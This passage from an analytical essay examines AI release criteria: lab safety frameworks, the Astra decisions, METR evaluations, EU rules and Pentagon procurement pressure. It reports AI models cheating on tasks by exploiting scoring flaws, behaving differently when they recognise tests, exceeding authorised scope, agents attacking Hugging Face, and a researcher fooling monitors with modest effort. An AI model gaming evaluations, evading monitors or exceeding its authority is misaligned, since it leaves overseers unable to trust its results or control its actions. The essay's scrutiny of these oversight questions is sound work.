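| Whose assumptions | Failures a day | Harm per failure | Expected harm a day | Cost of waiting a day | Decision |
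|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 1,000 | $50 | $50,000 | $100,000 | Release |
| Agency, using the 95% upper bound | 3,000 | $50 | $150,000 | $100,000 | Wait |
| Users' group | 1,000 | $200 | $200,000 | $100,000 | Wait |
| Users' group, with a higher cost of waiting | 1,000 | $200 | $200,000 | $300,000 | Release |

The agency and the users' group can honestly disagree about whether the system is ready. The agency may think its staff will correct most wrong answers, while the group is concerned about the rent that somebody misses before a correction arrives. The group might change its mind about delaying the release if it learned how many people get no help today. More trials would narrow the dispute about the failure rate but would not settle how much weight to give a missed rent payment.

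In the example, if the agency uses the upper bound instead of the expected rate, its decision changes and it withholds a service that by its own best estimate does more good than harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on events that have not yet happened, warns that such bounds can backfire in decision calculations, even though they look cautious. The paper recommends stating all prior knowledge openly and using the whole range of plausible rates. That is better statistics, but it gives a party that wants to launch more room to choose a convenient starting belief.

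The totals also don't show who bears the losses. The $100,000 cost of waiting might come out of a department's budget, while the $50,000 of harm falls on a thousand people who never agreed to it. Someone who thinks a government should not save its own money at the expense of benefit claimants could reject the launch even though the total harm is less than the cost of waiting.

Rare disasters make agreement even harder. Suppose the assistant could also leak every user's records, at a cost of $1 billion. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 10,000 each day, the expected loss is $100,000 a day, as much as the whole cost of waiting. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $1,000 a day. A test equal to a minute and a half of use is too small to show which estimate is right.

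Kaur uses the same reasoning to calculate how many trials a test needs. The evaluator decides how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and then calculates how much evidence would justify release. Suppose two evaluators initially think a model is equally likely to cause harm once in 10,000 uses or once in 20,000. One who considers an unsafe release 10 times as bad as a delay needs about 46,000 trials without harm, and one who considers it 100 times as bad needs about 92,000. After 60,000 trials without harm, the first would release the model and the second would keep testing.

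### Settling the judgement

Tests alone do not produce a release decision, but one way to make it is to fix a threshold before testing begins. Li and colleagues offer a version of this for AI systems. The developer chooses a tolerable chance that the next use will reveal a new kind of failure, then tests until the upper bound on that chance falls below the threshold. The calculation allows for repeated checks, so the developer cannot pass by checking often and stopping at a lucky moment. On records of real coding sessions, meeting a 10 percent tolerance took about 3,000 sessions on average. But the tolerance is still the developer's choice, and the method doesn't distinguish a trivial new failure from a terrible one.

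The main objection to a threshold is that it ignores the risks of waiting. Queensland Health's rule against severe defects ignored the danger that the old payroll system might collapse, and officials changed the rule when they came to fear that danger more than the defects. Defenders of thresholds can answer that the rule should include a procedure for exceptions, settled in advance and controlled by someone who gains nothing from the launch, so that people can at least see when an exception has been made.

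A threshold can also limit the reliability anyone may claim. Under the British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from a separate safety system. This seems sensible, because plant safety then does not depend on a reliability figure that nobody can check by testing.

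A signed acceptance of residual risk, such as an authority to operate, is more flexible because the signing official can weigh that risk against the consequences of delay. Critics can object that this official usually works for the organisation that wants the launch. For HealthCare.gov, the head of the agency signed in place of a lower-ranking official.

Even if readiness can't be measured objectively, somebody still judges whether a system is ready, and a signature records who did so and on what conditions. In the Phoenix case, nobody recorded the launch decision. A signature helps establish accountability after a failure but does less to prevent one, because having to sign restrains an official only if the official knows the facts and is in a position to refuse.

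A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The assistant's developer might argue that the assistant cannot leak users' records because it has no access to them, citing the system's design and an inspection of its permissions. Such evidence can cover rare failures that no feasible number of trials would reveal, and it is more convincing for a simple system. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers should design critical systems with few interacting parts, because otherwise nobody can analyse their reliability accurately.

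The developer writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so may select favorable evidence. Different kinds of evidence are also hard to combine. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that people did this in "an informal, non rigorous, and often unconvincing manner". They calculated that a good development record and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

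Supporters can reply that a written argument gives an outside reviewer specific claims to challenge. In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini also proposed treating confidence in a claim as a probability, so that doubt about an assumption carries through to the conclusion. Both approaches depend on a reviewer who has enough time and access, and no stake in the launch. The reviewers who declared Phoenix ready answered to the executives who wanted to launch it.

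An organisation can combine these methods by using thresholds for common failures, which tests of a practical size can measure, requiring a safety case for rare ones, and having a named official sign for the risk that remains. Evidence about rare and severe failures will usually be inconclusive, so the decision will depend on who has the burden of proof. The organisation needs to settle this in advance so that nobody can reverse it on the eve of a launch, as Thiokol's engineers felt had happened to them.

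## What criteria do AI developers use to decide on a release?

Developers of frontier models usually write their own release rules in a safety framework. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. All three leave the final judgement to people inside the company. The company can also rewrite its framework, much as the parties in Queensland rewrote their exit rule.

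### How Anthropic moved from rules to arguments

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic found specific rules hard to keep. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and instead required a positive case that a model was still well short of each threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in its log of policy updates that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

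Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the unconditional promise to pause. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, Anthropic explains that the total risk depends on all developers. It says that if a careful developer paused alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

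The argument has some force, since a lone pause does little good if a rival releases a similar model a few months later. But every leading developer can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that a company trying to lead on both capability and safety encourages its rivals to race too, and calls Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate".

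Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds. For each, the company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep at least its present protections, including software that screens requests, and security controls | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
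| The model can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | The same for well-funded attackers, including those who might steal the model |
| People rely on the model in sensitive work, where it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Publish its assessment of the models' behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | The model will not carry out such sabotage |
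| The model automates or dramatically speeds up research in key fields, for now AI research itself | Research stronger security, log all critical development work, test the models' alignment and get outside review | State-backed attackers, malicious employees and the model itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The last column puts the burden of proof on the developer, where Thiokol's engineers thought it belonged, but doesn't give a number for how strong the argument must be. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment, and says the best solution would be for third parties to judge the arguments.

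Until then, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The policy requires the board and the trust to approve explicitly only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same danger. In other cases, a board can still normally overrule a chief executive.

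At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk assessment, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These measures should make it harder for bad news to stay with a few people, as it did before the HealthCare.gov launch, but they do not give those employees any power over the release.

Anthropic's promise to delay now depends on its competitors. If it has a model past the automated research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. If a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match the safeguard but will not necessarily delay.

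Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so the first of these duties may rarely apply. Anthropic also remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

### The frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High ability in one of these areas could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a model with Critical ability could open new ones. A model would reach Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

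OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs them during development, and its framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a course of action. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision and can reverse it.

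In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it had strengthened the requirements for what it means in practice to "sufficiently minimize" risks. A critique published soon afterwards, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the structure more sensible than before but objected that the sections on safeguards barely specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The objection seems right, because test results alone do not determine how much risk is acceptable.

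OpenAI's framework also has a clause on competitors, which drew attention at the time, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's strictest duty also depends on competitors, since it begins only when no rival is near. To apply either clause, a company must know a good deal about its competitors' unreleased models and safeguards, which they have reasons to keep secret.

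Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets thresholds called critical capability levels. They cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and the company has begun to define levels for models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches a level, staff prepare a safety case, which the "appropriate corporate governance body" must find adequate before general release. Whether Google DeepMind adopts these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

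### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI applied its cybersecurity threshold to a model called Astra in August 2026. On 7 August, the company reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

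OpenAI acted because it could no longer show that Astra was below the threshold, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. NASA's managers, by contrast, wanted proof that the cold O-rings were dangerous before they would delay the launch.

The rating did not prevent a release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, as the company's first at the Critical level. Two days later OpenAI began giving access to a limited set of organisations. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said paying ChatGPT users would follow over the coming days. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

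The written criterion, the Critical threshold, required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards, but deciding whether refusals and restricted access were strong enough took judgement. The public uses a model whose dangerous abilities OpenAI has blocked rather than removed, so their safety depends on how hard the block is to get round. The release began 27 days after the first warning, which is little time to test safeguards for a level of ability that OpenAI had never dealt with before, although the company may have begun work on them earlier.

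In late September, however, OpenAI shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests. Reuters relayed this account from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

The Preparedness Framework's thresholds measure a model's capabilities, while the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour. The closest written rule is the requirement for sufficient safeguards, since a model with dangerous cyber abilities needs close control if it tends to exceed its instructions. But the framework sets no limit on how often a model can do this and still be released, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably took more judgement than rating GPT-6 Astra had. Earlier hacking incidents involving AI agents may also have contributed. The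 Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that several had already raised concern that year.

### When a model cheats on the test

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and lists the work in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR often reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. To measure it, METR collects tasks and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each.

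GPT-5.6 Sol handles tasks that take a person 11.3 hours (about a day and a half of work) if evaluators count cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours (nearly seven weeks of work) if they count it as success. A model cheats when it passes a task without doing it as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the measurement. A customer who wants working software should count a cheat as a failure. Assessing danger is harder, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, and a score of zero would then understate its ability. The high figure is also doubtful because METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks.

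### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test could hide a dangerous ability or behave better than it would in real use. Either would make the test results unreliable evidence for a release decision.

Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which came from tests. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. This shows that the model could recognise tests when asked, but not that it changed its behaviour as a result.

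Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document it published with that model in 2025, reports some evidence that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. Newer models are more capable, so these results may now understate the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

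That report is close to a safety case. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, makes eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, which Anthropic supports partly with its experience of earlier models and partly with its alignment tests. Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the damage if such misalignment exists. OpenAI made its own proposal for safety cases in September 2026.

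The claims in Anthropic's report are not independent. If a model recognises that it is being tested, the evidence about both its hidden abilities and its goals is weaker. Anthropic also anticipates in its policy that AI systems may do much of the research behind future risk assessments. People would then have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence.

Monitoring offers a partial check because it covers real work as well as tests. METR reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors. That conclusion depends on models continuing to write their plans where monitors can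 read them.

### How fast is too fast?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is its most precise and has been the hardest to apply. A developer meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is a factor of nine. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of a factor of 81. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

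Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough, because progress rises less than productivity does. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may well be too high.

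METR first reviewed Anthropic's evidence on this threshold in early 2026, in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and did not think the February report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

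Nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to separate 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate, for progress since October 2025, was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true rate could be well below or well above the threshold. METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and concluded that most of it was.

On 10 November Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. Zinner, whose newsletter lists a bot as co-author, quotes the statement from documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing the technology site Gizmodo, gives the same account. Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier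 it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

A threshold that takes expectations into account can trigger safeguards in time, whereas by the time benchmark scores show that research has sped up, the research is already done. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

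Outsiders also lack much of the evidence on current progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In comments quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The concern about helping other developers go faster is serious, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers cannot tell how much each consideration mattered.

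Anthropic had changed the threshold itself in July, adding that it would not be met if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. This made the threshold harder to meet shortly before the result became close, which resembles what happened in Queensland. But Anthropic published the change with its reasons, and four months later it declared the threshold met anyway.

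The declaration did not clearly require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy lists measures for this stage, such as logging critical work, but requires delay only in the situations involving competitors. Anthropic's pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November seems to have been voluntary. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the accompanying delay in training the company's next model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

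### Europe's acceptance criteria

The European Union asks developers to commit more clearly in advance. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a model.

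For each such risk, a developer must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, although it may add other metrics. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must then explain how the tiers determine whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and weaknesses in the safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must take suitable action, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and assess the risks again.

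The Code therefore requires a criterion but lets the developer choose it. A company can set a lenient tier, though it has to justify the choice in a document that the EU's regulator can read. In a case like Anthropic's, a developer that took the safety margin seriously would not treat 1.97 as safely below 2.

In May 2026, OpenAI responded to these rules with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authorised scope seems to belong under loss of control, which is not one of the three areas tracked by the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. That may change. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging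 Face* that the company planned to revise its rules after its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Amodei (2026) wants the law to go further than the Code. In addition to mandatory tests, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes evaluators embedded in the companies and speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Mathur reports that regulators could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases.

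### Requests from a government

Neither Anthropic's policy nor the Preparedness Framework has a clause on what to do when a government asks the developer to release a model sooner or hold one back. Anthropic's policy mentions legal requirements, which the company handles in separate documents, but a request is not a legal requirement. Google DeepMind aims to share information with the authorities if a model poses a serious and uncontrolled risk to public safety, but this does not cover how the company responds to a government's request.

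The EU Code comes closest to addressing government pressure on release decisions. It requires developers to describe whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, influences their decision to proceed. The requirement does not limit how much influence a government may have.

If a developer has no rule for handling government pressure, the executives who normally decide on a release also decide how to answer the government. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer must check that major contracts are consistent with the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a government contract that weakened protections against catastrophic misuse should at least get a review. But that policy covers only catastrophic risks. Most of Anthropic's limits on how customers may use its models are in its usage policy, which the officer's check does not cover.

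## How does the Pentagon press AI developers to deliver faster and with fewer limits?

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a note to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda from that day. Most of the strategy's orders go to Pentagon offices, but several change what a company must offer to win a contract (Department of War, 2026).

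### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon could not work with models that were "months or years old". He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with suppliers for putting the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release, and said this would be "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

The rule's deadline runs from a model's public release, so it shortens the period in which the government would test the model on government tasks and networks. It does not require developers to finish their own safety tests sooner, and OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without violating it. A supplier that wanted three months to test a military version would be at a disadvantage against one that was ready in four weeks.

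Hegseth also gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to write standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one that the developer's usage policy forbids. Developers forbid some uses because they object to them and others because they doubt that the model is good enough. The clause overrides both kinds of limit, so it allows legal uses that the model may handle badly.

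Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. The statutory exception protects the Pentagon's independent test office, which Congress created by statute, but many of the military's testing rules are only department policy. On its face, the waiver power also covers Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Michael also receives monthly progress reports on the main AI projects, so the official setting up the board has a stake in how fast they move.

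The memorandum treats testing mostly as a possible obstacle. Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that includes authorities to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, and ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He may have meant that officials should remove whatever delays testing, for instance by hiring more testers, but the last item suggests that he counted testing as one of these policies. He also asked for faster "reciprocity" in security authorisations, meaning that one official relies on another's assessment instead of repeating it. This saves work when two offices use a system in the same way, but is riskier when they don't.

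Anyone who refuses the Chief Digital and AI Office's request for data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to hold back, as it was on Thiokol's engineers. The office must also rank a wider group of AI projects "by speed and impact". The memorandum's closest thing to a quality measure is a benchmark for "model objectivity", which Hegseth aimed at ideological bias.

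### The military case for speed

Hegseth justified these orders by claiming that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't always behave as intended. He gave no estimate of either risk, and he made a single comparison for all systems, so it covers both a chatbot that fills in travel forms and the planned "Agent Network", which is to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

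The military has good reasons to hurry. An opponent may adopt the same technology first, and soldiers would then suffer for the delay. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said, as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Newer models may also be more reliable, as Hegseth claimed, so a slow update could leave troops with faults the developer has already fixed. With a payroll system, by contrast, the old software often works better than its replacement at first. But newer AI models aren't always more reliable. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved.

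As an example of the benefits, the Pentagon told Congress in May that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used its AI platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that this work traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The example doesn't measure the quality of the order. An exercise is a sensible place to test that, because a bad order there is unlikely to cause deaths.

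### ChatGPT's seven months

That platform is GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian personnel. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop called the launch "breakneck" and reported that users had no comprehensive guides or formal training. Many employees at first suspected a hoax, a virus or a security test, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026).

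ChatGPT took longer to reach GenAI.mil. OpenAI announced a custom version for the platform on 9 February 2026 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* reported that in June an OpenAI manager expected it to launch in early July, once it had its security certification. ChatGPT Mil went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported that xAI's Grok arrived the same day, although Breaking Defense had reported in February that the platform already had it.

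Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defence official who called preparing a model for the platform "arduous". Staff must find computing capacity, compile data and keep track of what each user may see. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for the model, while the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

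The 203 days do not prove that the Pentagon broke its 30-day rule. The 30 days start at a model's public release, and February's announcement was about a supplier new to the platform. Much of the work of building an environment for that supplier should not need repeating, so a fairer test would be how quickly OpenAI's later models reach GenAI.mil.

The former official was describing the process in general, so a shortage of computing capacity may have delayed ChatGPT as much as any security finding. The gap therefore does not prove that testers resisted pressure either. But the launch came about two months after OpenAI's own target, which suggests that an order from the top could not shorten the first security authorisation to a few weeks.

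This authorisation, like the one for HealthCare.gov, covers security. It allows ChatGPT Mil to handle sensitive but unclassified information, but it doesn't measure how often the system misreads, for example, a logistics officer's supply table. When the Pentagon announced the product, the expert Withers warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* that such systems "are not yet fully reliable" and that people may trust them too much. By then the Navy had told its commands to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April, Military Times reports, though it barred them from entering personal or health information.

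### A request for fewer refusals

Developers train their models to decline some requests. According to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase is in contract amendment P00003, which his news site, The Intercept, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the amendment's contents that day.

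OpenAI denies that it agreed to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft and that the Pentagon had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it.

A Justice Department lawyer acting for the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". The Pentagon now agrees with OpenAI that it released a draft by mistake, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

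The Pentagon's request isn't really in dispute, because OpenAI described the wording as the Pentagon's proposal in its denial. It is less clear whether OpenAI accepted that wording for a time. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. But agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and the 6 February paper could refer to a later version of P00003.

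There can be an honest reason to want fewer refusals, since a model that won't discuss explosives is useless to a bomb disposal team. But a refusal rate counts correct refusals as failures too. Suppose a model declines 50 of 1,000 requests, and 40 of those 50 were legitimate. A good supplier would work on the 40, but removing the other ten refusals would count just as much toward a target of "minimal" refusals.

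### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

These three companies and Anthropic had each signed a Pentagon contract in mid-2025, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes. The Pentagon then wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of the models on GenAI.mil. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI agreed early and even removed some restrictions in their models. OpenAI deliberated for months over whether its employees would tolerate the clause. It accepted, but kept ChatGPT's standard guardrails so that the model could still refuse requests. Some staff had argued for taking part so as not to give Grok an advantage, and when employees make that argument themselves, the Pentagon has little need to threaten the developer.

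The next step was to bring AI onto classified networks, which the military uses for work including mission planning and weapons targeting. OpenAI made its deal on 27 February, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic only hours earlier. He described OpenAI's deal as "definitely rushed".

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language OpenAI published with them is looser. It permits "all lawful purposes", and it bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If Pentagon policy stopped requiring human control, that limit might no longer apply.

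OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. This is clear for Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites with its January 2023 date, but less clear for the sentence on human control, which has no date. The reference to the directive may be more valuable, because it requires rigorous testing in realistic environments before anyone deploys AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system. This is a readiness criterion, although it doesn't specify what counts as passing. If OpenAI's reading is right, the Pentagon could not avoid this requirement in this contract by waiving or rewriting its own policy.

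OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It runs the model only in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over the safety software around it, and has engineers with security clearances working with the users. A weapon that must work without a connection can't use a cloud model, but the model can still help people choose targets, so the cloud restriction limits autonomous weapons much more than it limits targeting.

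After criticism that domestic surveillance was still possible, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on extra wording, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported before it was formally signed. The wording rules out intentional surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. Public criticism thus led to a clearer limit within days. Outsiders cannot check how the limit is enforced, because the Pentagon blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the amendment it released to The Intercept.

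Google gave up more control in its own classified deal, which it signed on 27 April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google must adjust its safety settings at the government's request. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the contract includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no veto. These details come from an anonymous source.

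Less is known about xAI's terms. None of the papers released to The Intercept for xAI or Google has an oversight section like OpenAI's, but the Pentagon has not yet handed over either company's classified agreement, which could contain one.

### Eight suppliers and a presidential directive

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which was added later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). One stated purpose is to "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments", according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), in which Senator Warren's office questions the agreements.

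Having several suppliers is good practice for a buyer. Queensland's officials felt they had little capacity to resist IBM. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. But having several suppliers also means the Pentagon loses less if one developer insists on a limit and leaves, and the remaining developers know this when they negotiate.

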